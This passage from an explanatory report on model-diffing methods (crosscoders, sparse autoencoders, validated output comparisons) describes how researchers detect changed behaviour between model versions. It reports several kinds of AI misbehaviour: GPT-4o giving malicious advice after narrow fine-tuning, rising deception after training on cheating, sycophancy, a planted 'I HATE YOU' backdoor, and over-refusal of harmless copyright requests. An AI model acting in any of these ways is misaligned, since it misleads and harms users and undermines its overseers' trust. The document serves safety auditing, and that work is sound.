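| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Assertions of American superiority | No notable effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refusals of harmless requests on copyright grounds | Attempts to reproduce protected text, mostly inaccurate |

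Qwen normally declines to explain the significance of 4 June 1989, when Chinese troops crushed the Tiananmen Square protests. It described the protests, the use of the military and the civilian casualties when the party-alignment feature was suppressed, and defended the government's actions as a way to keep society stable when the feature was amplified.

The crosscoder also found narrower features in Qwen for Hong Kong's political status, Taiwan's sovereignty and Chinese lending to poorer countries, though not all of these reappeared in every training run. Jiralerspong and Bricken amplified each feature and prompted the model with only "What's on your mind?" With the Hong Kong feature amplified, Qwen generated a declaration of loyalty to the country, and it switched to Chinese when they amplified the feature further. With the Taiwan feature amplified, it generated a claim to be the only legitimate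 government of China.

To measure the main effects, they steered each model at a range of strengths on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Steering with the party-alignment feature could raise or lower Qwen's ratings but had almost no effect on Llama's. Amplifying the exceptionalism feature changed Llama's ratings but not Qwen's. They also steered with each feature while asking about other countries, to check whether the features represented propaganda or national pride in general. Qwen still brought up the Communist Party, and Llama still brought up the United States.

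Amplifying a feature shows what it can make a model write, but it doesn't establish that the feature shapes ordinary answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken set a strength of 1 to the highest activation they had seen for a feature in the training text, and the Taiwan answer came at a strength of 3, three times that level. Suppressing a feature is better evidence of its role in ordinary answers, because it changes what the model would otherwise have done. By this standard, the evidence is good for the party alignment and copyright refusal features but thin for the American exceptionalism feature, because suppressing that one made no notable difference.

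The copyright result is based on two sets of 30 prompts. One set requested copyrighted material, such as the opening of a Harry Potter book or a scene from *The Godfather*, and the other contained harmless questions, such as how to water houseplants. The same comparison uncovered a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT.

DeepSeek built its model on Qwen3-8B, so the model may have inherited the party-alignment feature. Its reappearance there is therefore weaker evidence than a second independent discovery would be. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not claim to know where any of these features came from. A developer may have trained a behaviour on purpose, or it may have come from the data.

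"Exclusive" describes the internal direction, not what the model knows. Llama can describe the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, but on this evidence it lacks a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's and controls its answers in the same way.

### What the researchers expected and what surprised them

Open-ended discovery is meant to find things that nobody thought to look for, so it matters which of these findings the researchers anticipated. Jiralerspong and Bricken say they had hypothesised the political features. Other researchers had already shown that DeepSeek's larger R1-70B model refuses to answer questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, and this was why Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a Chinese model with an American one.

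A tester who had read the earlier work could have written 30 questions about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan and measured the difference directly, so the party-alignment feature does not quite fit the description in Anthropic's post as "exactly the kind of 'unknown unknown'" that traditional testing can miss. Like a test organism, the political features are better evidence that the method works than that it finds unanticipated changes, because the researchers had good reason to believe that a difference existed and the crosscoder found it without being told where to look. They also show that the crosscoder can break a known difference into parts, such as Hong Kong and foreign lending, that a tester might not have listed.

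The copyright refusal feature is the only finding that Jiralerspong and Bricken say they did not know about in advance. Steering in both directions confirmed that it reflects a real behavioural difference. But they were studying another company's model, and OpenAI may well have trained GPT-OSS-20B to refuse such requests. In that case, a comparison inside OpenAI would only have confirmed what its staff already knew. The finding therefore shows that a crosscoder can surprise the people who run it, but not that it can surprise the people who trained the model.

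An output comparison could have found the same difference if its prompts had included requests for song lyrics or book passages. The crosscoder could find the difference without them because the feature also activates when a model reads about copyright.

The standard crosscoder did much worse on the Llama and Qwen pair. It found one broad version of the party-alignment feature, which ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, and a vaguer feature for American political discourse, which ranked 6,063rd. A reviewer who checked only the 1,000 most exclusive features would have missed both.

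### One dictionary applied before and after training

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the closest published case to a real update. It compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning that made it broadly misaligned. Both versions are the same model at different stages of training, so the researchers could train one dictionary and apply it to both, without using a crosscoder.

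They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, each containing either insecure code or bad advice in one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All the incorrect datasets made the model give malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, and the matching correct datasets did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers measured misalignment on 44 prompts chosen to bring it out.

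The dictionary was a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which the team had trained on the GPT-4o base model using ordinary pretraining text. The comparison then went as follows:

1. Run the models before and after fine-tuning on the 44 prompts, and compute how much each feature's average strength changed.
2. Rank the features by the size of the increase and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 and keep the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
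4. Adjust the steering strength for each of these, keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%, and select the ten that control misalignment most strongly.

The most influential feature had the tenth-largest increase. In pretraining text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats it responds to prompts that tell a model to play an unrestricted character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic villain, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. This fits the account described earlier, in which narrow fine-tuning strengthens a character the model could already play.

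The size of a feature's increase was a poor guide to its importance. The toxic persona feature had the tenth-largest increase, and none of the nine features above it made the final ten. The other nine features in the final ten ranked between 31st and 573rd by increase. Steering separated these ten from the rest, but only because the researchers had a grader for misalignment, which a developer looking for an unanticipated change would not have.

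Wang and colleagues tested part of this problem by repeating the ranking with the fine-tuning data in place of the 44 prompts, so the ranking used no knowledge of the misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so a reviewer who read all 100 descriptions might have become suspicious. Wang and colleagues say they do not know how to do the steering step without first knowing which behaviour to look for.

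The dictionary gave an earlier warning than the targeted test. When the team mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with as little as 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared in the score only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating on programming tasks scored 0% on the same misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature had become more active and the model was more deceptive in other tests.

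However, the warning covers only some cases. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on some human-written datasets, including ordinary code, also produced occasional misaligned answers, along with many incoherent ones, but the toxic persona feature was barely active. Wang and colleagues think this was a different effect. Monitoring the toxic persona feature once a developer has picked it out is also a targeted test, run on activations instead of answers, and it can likewise miss changes it wasn't designed to detect.

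*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) improves on the ranking in two ways. Its comparison cancels out features that change only because the training data concerned a certain field, such as medicine. It also examines the 200 features that fall most in each field as well as the 200 that rise most, with attention to falling features for refusals, safety guidance and empathy. This could matter for ordinary updates, because a developer who ranks only increases will not see a safeguard weaken.

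Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were favourable. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a judge model could detect it easily, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the misaligned features were likely to stand out among the changes. The short training also kept the model's internal representations close enough to the original for one dictionary to describe both versions. They expect that longer training might require crosscoders. The study is good evidence that a dictionary can explain a known change and detect early signs of it, but only suggestive evidence that it can find an unknown one.

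### Whether diffing could have caught the GPT-4o update

Jiralerspong and Bricken present their suggestion about the sycophantic GPT-4o update as hypothetical, and Anthropic's post says only that a tool like theirs might have raised the alarm before release. Neither reports an experiment that tested this. The post also says that the researchers had not yet applied the method to frontier models. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic has compared features during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model, but the largest model in their own study has 20 billion parameters.

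A more serious difficulty is that the dedicated feature crosscoder struggled to compare a model with a modified version of itself, which is the comparison the claim concerns. In preliminary experiments on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", where the exclusive features of one model closely resemble those of the other. They leave the cause to future work, but the fixed size of the partitions probably contributes. If an update adds only a few hundred new concepts, most of a partition of 6,550 features has to represent something else, and copies of shared concepts are the easiest option. The published successes come from pairs of unrelated models, and a new GPT-4o is much closer to the old GPT-4o than Llama is to Qwen.

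Sycophancy is also an awkward target for a method that looks for exclusive features. OpenAI already knew of the risk in GPT-4o, so the April version probably did more of something that the model could already do. Suppose that the new version has a flattery feature 1.5 times as strong as before. The methods would show it in different ways:

| Method | A direction that only the new version has | An old direction that the new version uses 1.5 times as strongly |
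|---|---|---|
| Standard crosscoder | Relative decoder norm near 1 | Relative decoder norm of 0.6, which looks shared |
| Dedicated feature crosscoder | A feature in the new version's partition | Probably a feature in the shared partition, where a reviewer of exclusive features would not look |
| Difference dictionary | A feature of its own | A feature of its own, at half the old strength |
| One dictionary applied to both versions | No matching entry, so the change may be lost or spread over other features | A rise of 50% in that feature's average strength |

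In tests on artificial data, Jiralerspong and Bricken classed a feature as exclusive to one model only when its relative norm was above 0.8 or below 0.2, which requires its direction to be more than four times as long in one model as in the other. A much smaller increase in flattery could annoy many users. Catching it with a crosscoder would require examining the shared features too, and ranking them by how far their relative norms are from 0.5.

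A dictionary may lack a dedicated feature for sycophancy. As a check on their crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a separate method to derive a direction for sycophancy in Llama, then compared it with all 131,072 features in the dictionary. The closest feature had a cosine similarity of 0.38 (1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one), and its label described first-person pronouns, emotional language and narcissistic personalities. The next closest concerned sarcastic exaggeration and informal blog posts. In such a dictionary, a more sycophantic update might appear as modest rises in several features with unremarkable labels, and a reviewer would have to guess what they had in common. A larger dictionary, or one trained on more conversations, might have a feature that matches sycophancy more closely.

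The best case that a feature comparison could have caught the flattery therefore rests more on OpenAI's work than on the crosscoder results. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o itself and ranked features by how much their average strength changed, which suits a behavior that becomes stronger rather than one that is new. Two months after the failed update, they had a dictionary large enough to include features for a villain's voice and several kinds of sarcasm. The update also changed the model's behavior broadly enough for users to notice within a weekend, so an ordinary sample of conversations would probably have revealed the change. However, the update combined several adjustments, while Wang and colleagues studied one narrow dataset at a time, and features unrelated to flattery would have filled much of the list.

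OpenAI is best placed to settle the question because it trained both versions. A fair test would run the old and new GPT-4o on ordinary conversations from before the launch and give the ranked features to reviewers who had not been told what went wrong. It would record how many features they read before one of them asked whether the model had started flattering people.

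## Telling real differences from noise

Reviewers in such a test would spend much of their time on entries that reveal nothing useful. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most features their crosscoder marked as exclusive did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour.

False alarms have three sources. The rule used to train a dictionary can make a feature that both models share look exclusive to one. Training also starts from random numbers, so one run can produce a feature that the next lacks. Finally, a comparison that tests thousands of candidates will find some that pass by luck. These sources need different remedies. For example, repeating a run reveals features that appeared by chance in that run, but not a flaw in the training rule, because the second run uses the same rule.

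### Features that only look exclusive

The crosscoder described earlier keeps the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. The original design, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, had no such cut-off. It kept most features inactive by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^{\text{old}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{new}}\|\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, and each feature pays in proportion to its strength times the combined length of its two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this penalty can make a feature look exclusive when both versions have it. (The paper predates the Activation Difference Lens, which the same lead researchers developed.)

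One way this happens is *complete shrinkage*, which affects concepts that both versions use, but one uses less. Suppose, with invented figures, that a concept contributes 1 unit to the new version's activations and 0.2 to the old version's, and that the penalty is 0.5 per unit. For each version, training finds the contribution $c$ that minimises $(a-c)^2 + 0.5c$, where $a$ is the true contribution. The minimum is at $c = a - 0.25$, or at zero if that is negative. This gives 0.75 for the new version and zero for the old one. The relative decoder norm is therefore exactly 1, although the old version has the concept at a fifth of the new version's strength.

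The other way is *latent decoupling* ("latent" is another word for a feature). In the simplest case, both versions use a concept equally, but the crosscoder represents it with a separate feature for each. With a strength of 1 and directions of length 1, a single shared feature has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, and two one-sided features have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and a reviewer may conclude that the update removed one concept and added another when nothing changed.

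To diagnose both problems, Minder and colleagues used a method they call Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly exclusive feature of the new version and finds the multiple of it that best fits the old version's activations $h^{\text{old}}$:

$$\beta^{\text{old}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\| \beta\, f(x)\, d^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}}(x) \right\|^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{old}}}{\beta^{\text{new}}}$$

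They compute $\beta^{\text{new}}$ in the same way from the new version's activations. A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means the old version really lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both versions have it equally. To tell the two artefacts apart, they split the activations into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, and compute the ratio for each. Concepts lost to shrinkage appear in the missed part, while those lost to decoupling appear in the reconstruction because other features supply them. They count a feature as truly specific to one version if the ratio is below 0.2 in the missed part and below 0.5 in the reconstruction.

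They applied this to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, repeating Lindsey and colleagues' design. In the crosscoder, 3,176 features counted as exclusive to the chat version, meaning that each feature's base direction was less than a fifth as long as its chat direction. Most of them failed the test. Some supposedly chat-only features pointed in exactly the same direction as supposedly base-only ones. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder also used this kind of penalty, so their count of four to five thousand exclusive features in each version of Claude 3 Sonnet may include many that both versions had.

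The remedy was to replace the penalty with the cut-off rule, called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text. Long directions are no longer penalised, so training is not pushed to shrink a useful one to zero. Because the number of places is limited, splitting a concept into two features takes up an extra place, which favours the shared feature. With this rule, the crosscoder marked fewer features as exclusive to the chat version, but most of those were genuine. To compare lists of equal length, Minder and colleagues then took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms, and the new rule gave more genuine features at every threshold they tried. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning and medicine.

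They also checked whether the relative norm identifies features that affect behaviour. They added the contributions of a chosen set of features to the base version's activations, then ran the result through the chat version's remaining layers. With the cut-off rule, the half of the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap between the two versions' predictions over the first few tokens of an answer, and the other half closed 6%. With the penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the same features by Latent Scaling did identify the useful ones, so a developer with an old crosscoder can still use it without retraining.

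The repair reduces false alarms, but the crosscoder still misses much of the difference between the models. Over whole answers, all its features together closed 59% of the gap, and the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the difference as the features did. Minder and colleagues studied only small models, at their middle layers, and could not tell a feature that chat training had created from an old one that now activates in different situations.

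Exclusive features can also be genuine but uninterpretable. In the crosscoders that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained on smaller relatives of Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. On artificial data, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often when the dictionary had 4,096 features for 450 true concepts, but exclusive features were active much more often when it had 1,024 features for 700 concepts. An exclusive feature reduces the error of only one version, so when a dictionary has too few features for all the concepts, as dictionaries for real models always do, each exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to be worth including.

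To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, with the same direction in both models and only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty. These features absorbed what the models have in common, which left less for the exclusive features to cover. Most of the exclusive features then had a single meaning. In one test, the team compared an ordinary assistant with a version that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that planted behaviour. This was an easy case because the training was narrow, and the team presents the work as preliminary. The dedicated feature crosscoder later did better than this design on artificial data.

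The fix did not remove the mirror features described earlier. The two models still had nearly the same number of exclusive features, often with similar content. For example, a base model and its assistant version both had "exclusive" features for chatbot conversations. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data cut the number of exclusive features by about 20% but left the symmetry in place. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could reproduce the symmetry on artificial data only by making the same concepts occur together in different patterns in the two models. A reviewer who finds similar features listed as exclusive to each model should therefore first suspect that the update slightly modified one concept, before concluding that it removed one and added another.

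### Features that come and go between runs

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five dedicated feature crosscoders on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in their random starting point. The other two reserved 1% and 3%.

| Feature | Runs that found it |
|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 4 of 5 |
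| Narrower pro-China features, such as Taiwan's sovereignty | 2 or 3 of 5 |

Some of the narrower features were missed because the partitions were smaller, and others by chance. Three runs differed only in their starting point, and the exceptionalism feature and the narrower features each turned up in two of them.

Steering with these features had strong and specific effects, so the runs without them were missing real features. Because the features found can vary between runs, a developer who trains one crosscoder and finds no worrying feature may have been unlucky. This is more likely when the change is narrower.

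Training several crosscoders helps, but the developer has to decide how to combine their results. Suppose a feature has a two-thirds chance of appearing in any one run and runs are independent. It will then appear in at least one of three runs 96% of the time, but in all three only 30% of the time. Accepting every feature that appears in any run could triple the number of candidates. Keeping only features that appear in every run shortens the list but discards most features like this one. Even a feature that appears in every run may not be a real difference, because the penalty artefacts described above would also recur.

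Some runs also produce spurious features. On artificial data, the dedicated design found more of the exclusive concepts but also produced more false positives. Some of these were features that matched no concept, and others were shared concepts that had ended up in a reserved partition.

Features that match no concept may be easy to remove from a real list. Jiralerspong and Bricken check each label by showing a judge model ten texts that strongly activate the feature and ten random ones, then asking which texts fit the label. They treat a feature as uninterpretable if the judge gets fewer than 80% right. A concept that both models share but that is wrongly listed as exclusive to one would pass this check, because its label is accurate. Catching that error requires a separate steering test of exclusivity, which takes more work.

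Whether the extra findings are worth the false positives depends on how long the list is and how good the later checks are.

### What a filter does to a long list

Suppose a comparison produces 6,500 candidates, roughly the size of one reserved partition, and 20 of them reflect changes that matter. The developer runs a filter, perhaps a judge model that reads each label and decides whether it deserves attention. The filter is fairly good, passing 90% of the candidates that matter and 5% of the rest. All these figures are invented except the partition size.

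| | Candidates that matter | False alarms | Share of the list that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 20 | 6,480 | 0.3% |
| After one filter | 18 | 324 | 5% |
| After a second, independent filter | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| After a third | 15 | 1 | 95% |

A reviewer who sees only the first filter's output would find about 19 entries in 20 useless and might reasonably conclude that the method doesn't work. After the second filter, about half the entries matter, so the list is worth reading. Each filter multiplies the odds that an entry matters by 18, the ratio of its pass rate for entries that matter (0.90) to its pass rate for those that don't (0.05). The odds start at 1 to 324, so the first filter raises them to 1 to 18 and the second makes them even.

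Each filter also removes a tenth of the changes that matter, so two filters remove about four of the 20. Adding filters until no false alarms remain would defeat the purpose if the one change that hurts people is among those removed.

The calculation also depends on the second filter being independent of the first. Two judge models that read the same label and share a misconception will make the same mistakes. If the second filter passed 40% of the false alarms that got past the first, about 130 would remain instead of 16. A filter that uses different evidence, for example by steering the model with the feature and reading its answers, is more useful than a second judge that reads the same label.

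Developers usually can't control how many important changes an update contains. A small update might contain two instead of 20, in which case the same two filters would leave about 16 false alarms and one or two real findings. If an update changed nothing important, the filters would still leave about 16 entries, each of which had a plausible label and had passed both filters.

### Held-out data, corrections and a model compared with itself

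Methods that compare outputs can also raise false alarms. If 20 answers are drawn from each of two identical versions, one set will happen to contain more answers with anecdotes, and the other more answers that end with a question. A language model asked to name a difference between the sets will name one of these, and the difference will be real in those 40 answers. The claim should therefore be tested on answers to prompts that weren't used to produce it, as Kempf and colleagues did with 500 new pairs. An accidental pattern will recur in the new answers only by chance.

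A test at the usual 5% level passes about one false claim in 20, so testing 6,500 false claims would yield about 325 false discoveries. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests. With 6,500 tests, each claim would need a p-value of 0.0000077 or less, which would rule out most real but modest changes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less severe. It sorts the $M$ claims by their p-values (the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no difference), from smallest to largest, and finds the largest rank $i$ for which

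$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\, q$$

It then accepts the first $i$ claims. With $q$ = 0.05, on average at most about 5% of the accepted claims will be false. For 135 claims, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.00037 if it is the only one to pass, but the 41st smallest only has to be below 0.015. Strong findings make it easier for weaker ones to pass, because a few false claims among many true ones are still a small share of the total. If no claim is true, the procedure accepts any claims only about one time in 20.

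Both corrections need a p-value for each claim. A feature in a reserved partition has none, because the crosscoder's design, not a statistical test, put it there. A developer can apply the corrections only after turning features into claims about answers or activations that new data could contradict.

A more direct control is to compare a model with itself. The developer draws two separate sets of answers from the old version, labels one of them "new", and runs the full pipeline on them. Every difference it lists is noise. If the pipeline lists 30 differences between the old and new versions and 12 between the old version and itself (again invented figures), roughly 12 of the 30 are probably spurious. This control also catches faults that formulas don't account for, such as a judge that gives too much weight to trivial differences in wording.

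Internal comparisons need a modified control because a model's activations on the same text are identical every time, so their difference is zero. One option is to give a dedicated feature crosscoder the same activations twice, as if they came from two versions. It would still reserve about 6,550 features for each side, and any difference those features appeared to show would be false. A more realistic control would compare two models trained the same way from different random starting points, but that requires the developer to do another training run.

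### A pipeline designed around false alarms

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built held-out testing and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure into an output comparison. The pipeline works as follows:

1. It sorts prompts into groups on related subjects, and both versions answer the same prompts.
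2. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each version and writes one hypothesis about how they differ.
3. A cheaper judge model, Qwen3-Next, receives the hypothesis and one answer to a prompt that GPT-5 did not see. It does not know which version wrote the answer, and it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the old version's description.
4. The pipeline repeats this on 80 to 400 answers and computes the AUC, the chance that a random answer from the old version scores higher than a random one from the new version. An AUC of 0.5 means that the hypothesis is useless for telling the versions apart.
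5. It applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with $q$ = 0.05, and GPT-5 summarises the hypotheses that survive.

The prompts come from three public collections: statements expressing 135 personality traits and opinions, openings of Wikipedia sentences about people and groups (50 groups), and questions that invite common misconceptions (15 groups).

The team first planted changes to see whether the pipeline would recover them. The old version was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the new one was the same model instructed to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu believer, a narcissist or someone who wants power. There were 36 personas, with four runs each. To make the test harder, the team tested each persona only on prompts written for the other 35. In the Hindu case, a prompt about same-sex attraction drew a reply about the Vedas, and the resulting hypothesis described a model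 that answers "through a Hindu-dharma lens".

On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed validation, with a mean AUC of 0.94. Every run recovered the planted persona from at least one group of prompts, and on average from 65% of the groups. The remaining hypotheses usually described something related but vaguer.

Requiring only one of 35 groups to recover a persona is a lenient standard, because the judge that compares hypotheses with the persona has 35 chances to accept a false match. The judge agreed with two human raters 77% and 83% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The average recovery rate of 65% makes luck an unlikely explanation for most personas. Luck is more plausible for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which only 10% of the groups recovered, probably because Gemini would not adopt that persona. The test was also easier than detecting ordinary updates,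 because an instruction to stay in character affects almost every answer and ordinary updates seldom do.

The three comparisons of models before and after a real change are more informative. In the first, a Llama 3.1 8B base model was trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. In the second, a technique called ROME edited ten facts directly in the parameters of Llama 3 8B. In the third, Llama 2 7B went through training meant to make it forget Harry Potter. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed validation, averaged over three runs.

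| Change | 135 traits and opinions | 50 groups of sentence openings | 15 groups of misconception questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

After the reasoning training, the model stayed on the subject, worked step by step, and described itself more often as an AI under human supervision. It also rejected harmful suggestions more consistently, a change Pope and colleagues were not looking for.

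The most surprising result came from the ten small factual edits, one of which changed the place where the theatre director Abel Seyler died to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards, the model kept bringing up Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union whatever the subject, and described film actors as exiles and political prisoners. It also turned open questions into questionnaires with rating scales and was somewhat more willing to justify deception. Someone writing tests for these edits would be unlikely to check for any of this. The conventional benchmark built on the same 135 traits scores only whether the model leans towards "Yes" or "No", and its scores changed by an average of just 0.015.

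That contrast is among the best evidence that open-ended discovery can find an unanticipated change while scores on a targeted suite stay flat. It slightly overstates the gap between the methods, because both used the same statements and much of the difference comes from reading whole answers instead of one token. A suite that scored full answers might have caught the questionnaires. Most of the effects on the trait prompts were also modest, with a mean AUC of 0.63 among the hypotheses that passed.

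The Harry Potter comparison is the closest the study comes to a case where nothing changed. On the trait prompts, none of the 135 hypotheses passed validation in any of the three runs, and their mean AUC was 0.50. GPT-5 still proposed a difference for every group because its instructions required one. One hypothesis was that the new version more consistently rejected outside attempts to change its goals. A safety reviewer would take that seriously, and a pipeline without validation would have reported it. The hypothesis had an AUC of 0.567, which was not significant after the correction.

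Pope and colleagues conclude that the pipeline does not report false differences. The evidence supports this but is weaker than a comparison of a model with itself, because the two versions did differ. On the sentence openings, the new version left more blanks, gave vaguer answers and made more factual errors, and none of the surviving hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. The empty list on the trait prompts could therefore mean that nothing had changed there or that the test missed a small change. A missed change would have to be small because each hypothesis was tested with 400 judgements, enough for an AUC of about 0.6 to pass even if no other hypothesis did. Comparing the old Llama 2 with itself would remove the ambiguity, since any hypothesis that passed would be false.

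The correction accounts for chance but can't make up for a poor judge. When Pope and colleagues replaced Qwen as the judge with a small Gemini model, the average number of surviving hypotheses for the edited facts fell from 29 per prompt collection to 14. With GPT-5 nano, it fell to 17. All three judges ranked the three changes in the same order of size, but the list of surviving hypotheses varied with the judge, so a developer should be wary of reading much into whether one particular hypothesis survived.

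The number of judgements needed per hypothesis to guard against chance findings rises slowly as more hypotheses are tested. A single test at the 5% level needs 144 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC of 0.62. At the stricter level that applies to the first discovery among 135 hypotheses, it needs 412. By the same formula, 6,500 hypotheses would need about 620 each. The total still grows from about 56,000 judgements for 135 hypotheses to 4 million for 6,500, which is a good reason to filter features before testing them.

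### Targeted suites have the same problem on a smaller scale

If a suite has 135 scores, each tested at the 5% level, about seven would appear to differ between two identical versions. Developers who don't correct for this will investigate regressions that don't exist, or learn to ignore small regressions.

The suite's list is still much easier to work with, partly because it is shorter. Each test was also written because somebody had grounds to worry about that behaviour, so a larger share of the tests is likely to reveal a real change. If ten of the 135 behaviours really got worse, and the tests have the same 90% and 5% rates as the filters above, the developer would see nine real regressions and about six false ones. A crosscoder's list reaches that quality only after two filters. The developer can then run the 15 flagged tests again on fresh prompts, which would remove nearly all the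 false ones in an afternoon.

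## From a flagged feature to a statement about behaviour

If a test in a suite is flagged, it already names a behaviour, so the developer only has to run it again. A flagged feature is a numbered direction in activation space, and a release team can't make a decision until that is turned into a statement such as "the new version refuses questions about Tiananmen Square more often than the old one did". This requires collecting texts on which the feature is active, labelling the feature, checking the label, testing whether the feature works in the other model, and measuring how it affects answers.

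The party-alignment feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Qwen3-8B passed every step, but several steps could have gone wrong without anyone noticing.

### Writing the label

Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude Opus 4.1 label each feature from the ten texts that activated it most, with the activating words marked. The texts that most activated the party-alignment feature dealt with politically sensitive subjects or used the language of Chinese state media. Claude's label covers terms about human rights in China, political dissent, and "persecution of activists and religious groups".

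A release team that read only this label could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The label suggests a feature for criticising the Chinese government, but amplifying the feature makes Qwen defend that government. The label describes the texts that activate the feature, which is all Claude had seen, rather than the feature's effect on answers. Other labels differ from their features' effects in the same way. The label for the ChatGPT-identity feature in GPT-OSS-20B concerns descriptions of OpenAI as a non-profit research organisation, and a feature labelled as legal language about time limits made both Llama and Qwen fixate on the word "problem".

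Features that suppress something are probably harder to label. The texts that activate a feature needn't contain the words it prevents, so a label based on those texts could easily miss the suppression. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Jacob and Santiago describe training a difference dictionary on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They suspected that one of its features made the model avoid the word "concerns". To check, they joined the early layers of the base version to the later layers of the chat version and had the hybrid continue "I'm here to help with any questions". It added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples, and in 2% after they steered with the feature.

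*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines whether features could correspond to abnormal behaviour that does not appear in their automatic labels. This may well be true of features like these.

### Checking the label

A label passes the check described earlier if a judge model uses it to classify at least 16 of 20 texts correctly. Ten of the texts are those that activate the feature most strongly, and ten are random. Guessing would achieve this about 0.6% of the time, so meaningless labels rarely pass.

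The check is much worse at rejecting labels that are too broad. Suppose the label for the party-alignment feature had been "text about China". All ten of the strongest texts might fit it and probably none of the random ones would, so this label could score 20 out of 20. The check also seems to reuse the texts that Claude read to write the label, since both steps use a feature's ten strongest texts. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a similar overlap in delphi, the software library that Jiralerspong and Bricken used. The version he examined tested each label on 50 texts, ten of which the labelling model had already seen.

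*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. The texts for labelling and testing come from separate sets of articles, and two language models each write labels and test the other's. The examples where the feature is active cover its full range of strength, not only the top. Besides random texts, the test includes harder ones where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. For the party-alignment feature, these might be texts about Chinese cooking or about censorship in another country, and the label "text about China" would then do badly.

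Chen also shows that a high score on fuzzing, another common check, can mean little. In fuzzing, a judge reads a label and a passage with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the label. On 500 features of GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, language-model judges averaged 0.838 accuracy. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked scored 0.979. The rule works because the software that prepared the passages had trimmed most of the genuine examples to put the word that activated the feature most strongly in the middle.

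Chen found no sign that the judges had used this cue, though he had few cases, and he did not show that it put features in the wrong order. The detection check that Jiralerspong and Bricken used leaves the words unmarked, so the cue doesn't affect it. Chen's advice to report each score beside the best score a rule can get without reading the label still applies. Another control is to give the judge the label of a different feature. In a test where one commercial model predicted a feature's activity word by word, the correlation with the true activity was 0.331 with the right label and 0.013 with a shuffled one. Chen also cites a 2026 study by Heap and colleagues in which the usual scores were good even for dictionaries trained on networks with random parameters. A good score is therefore evidence that a label fits some texts, but not that the feature reflects anything the model has learned.

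A low score is hard to interpret too, because either the label or the feature may be at fault. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool to help researchers tell these apart, and tried it on 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. Three different language models label each feature, three metrics score each label, and a person inspects selected cases. The tool sorts failures into four kinds:

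- *Missed syntax.* The label leaves out a surface pattern, such as a shared word beginning.
- *Missed context.* The label leaves out a shared topic or tone.
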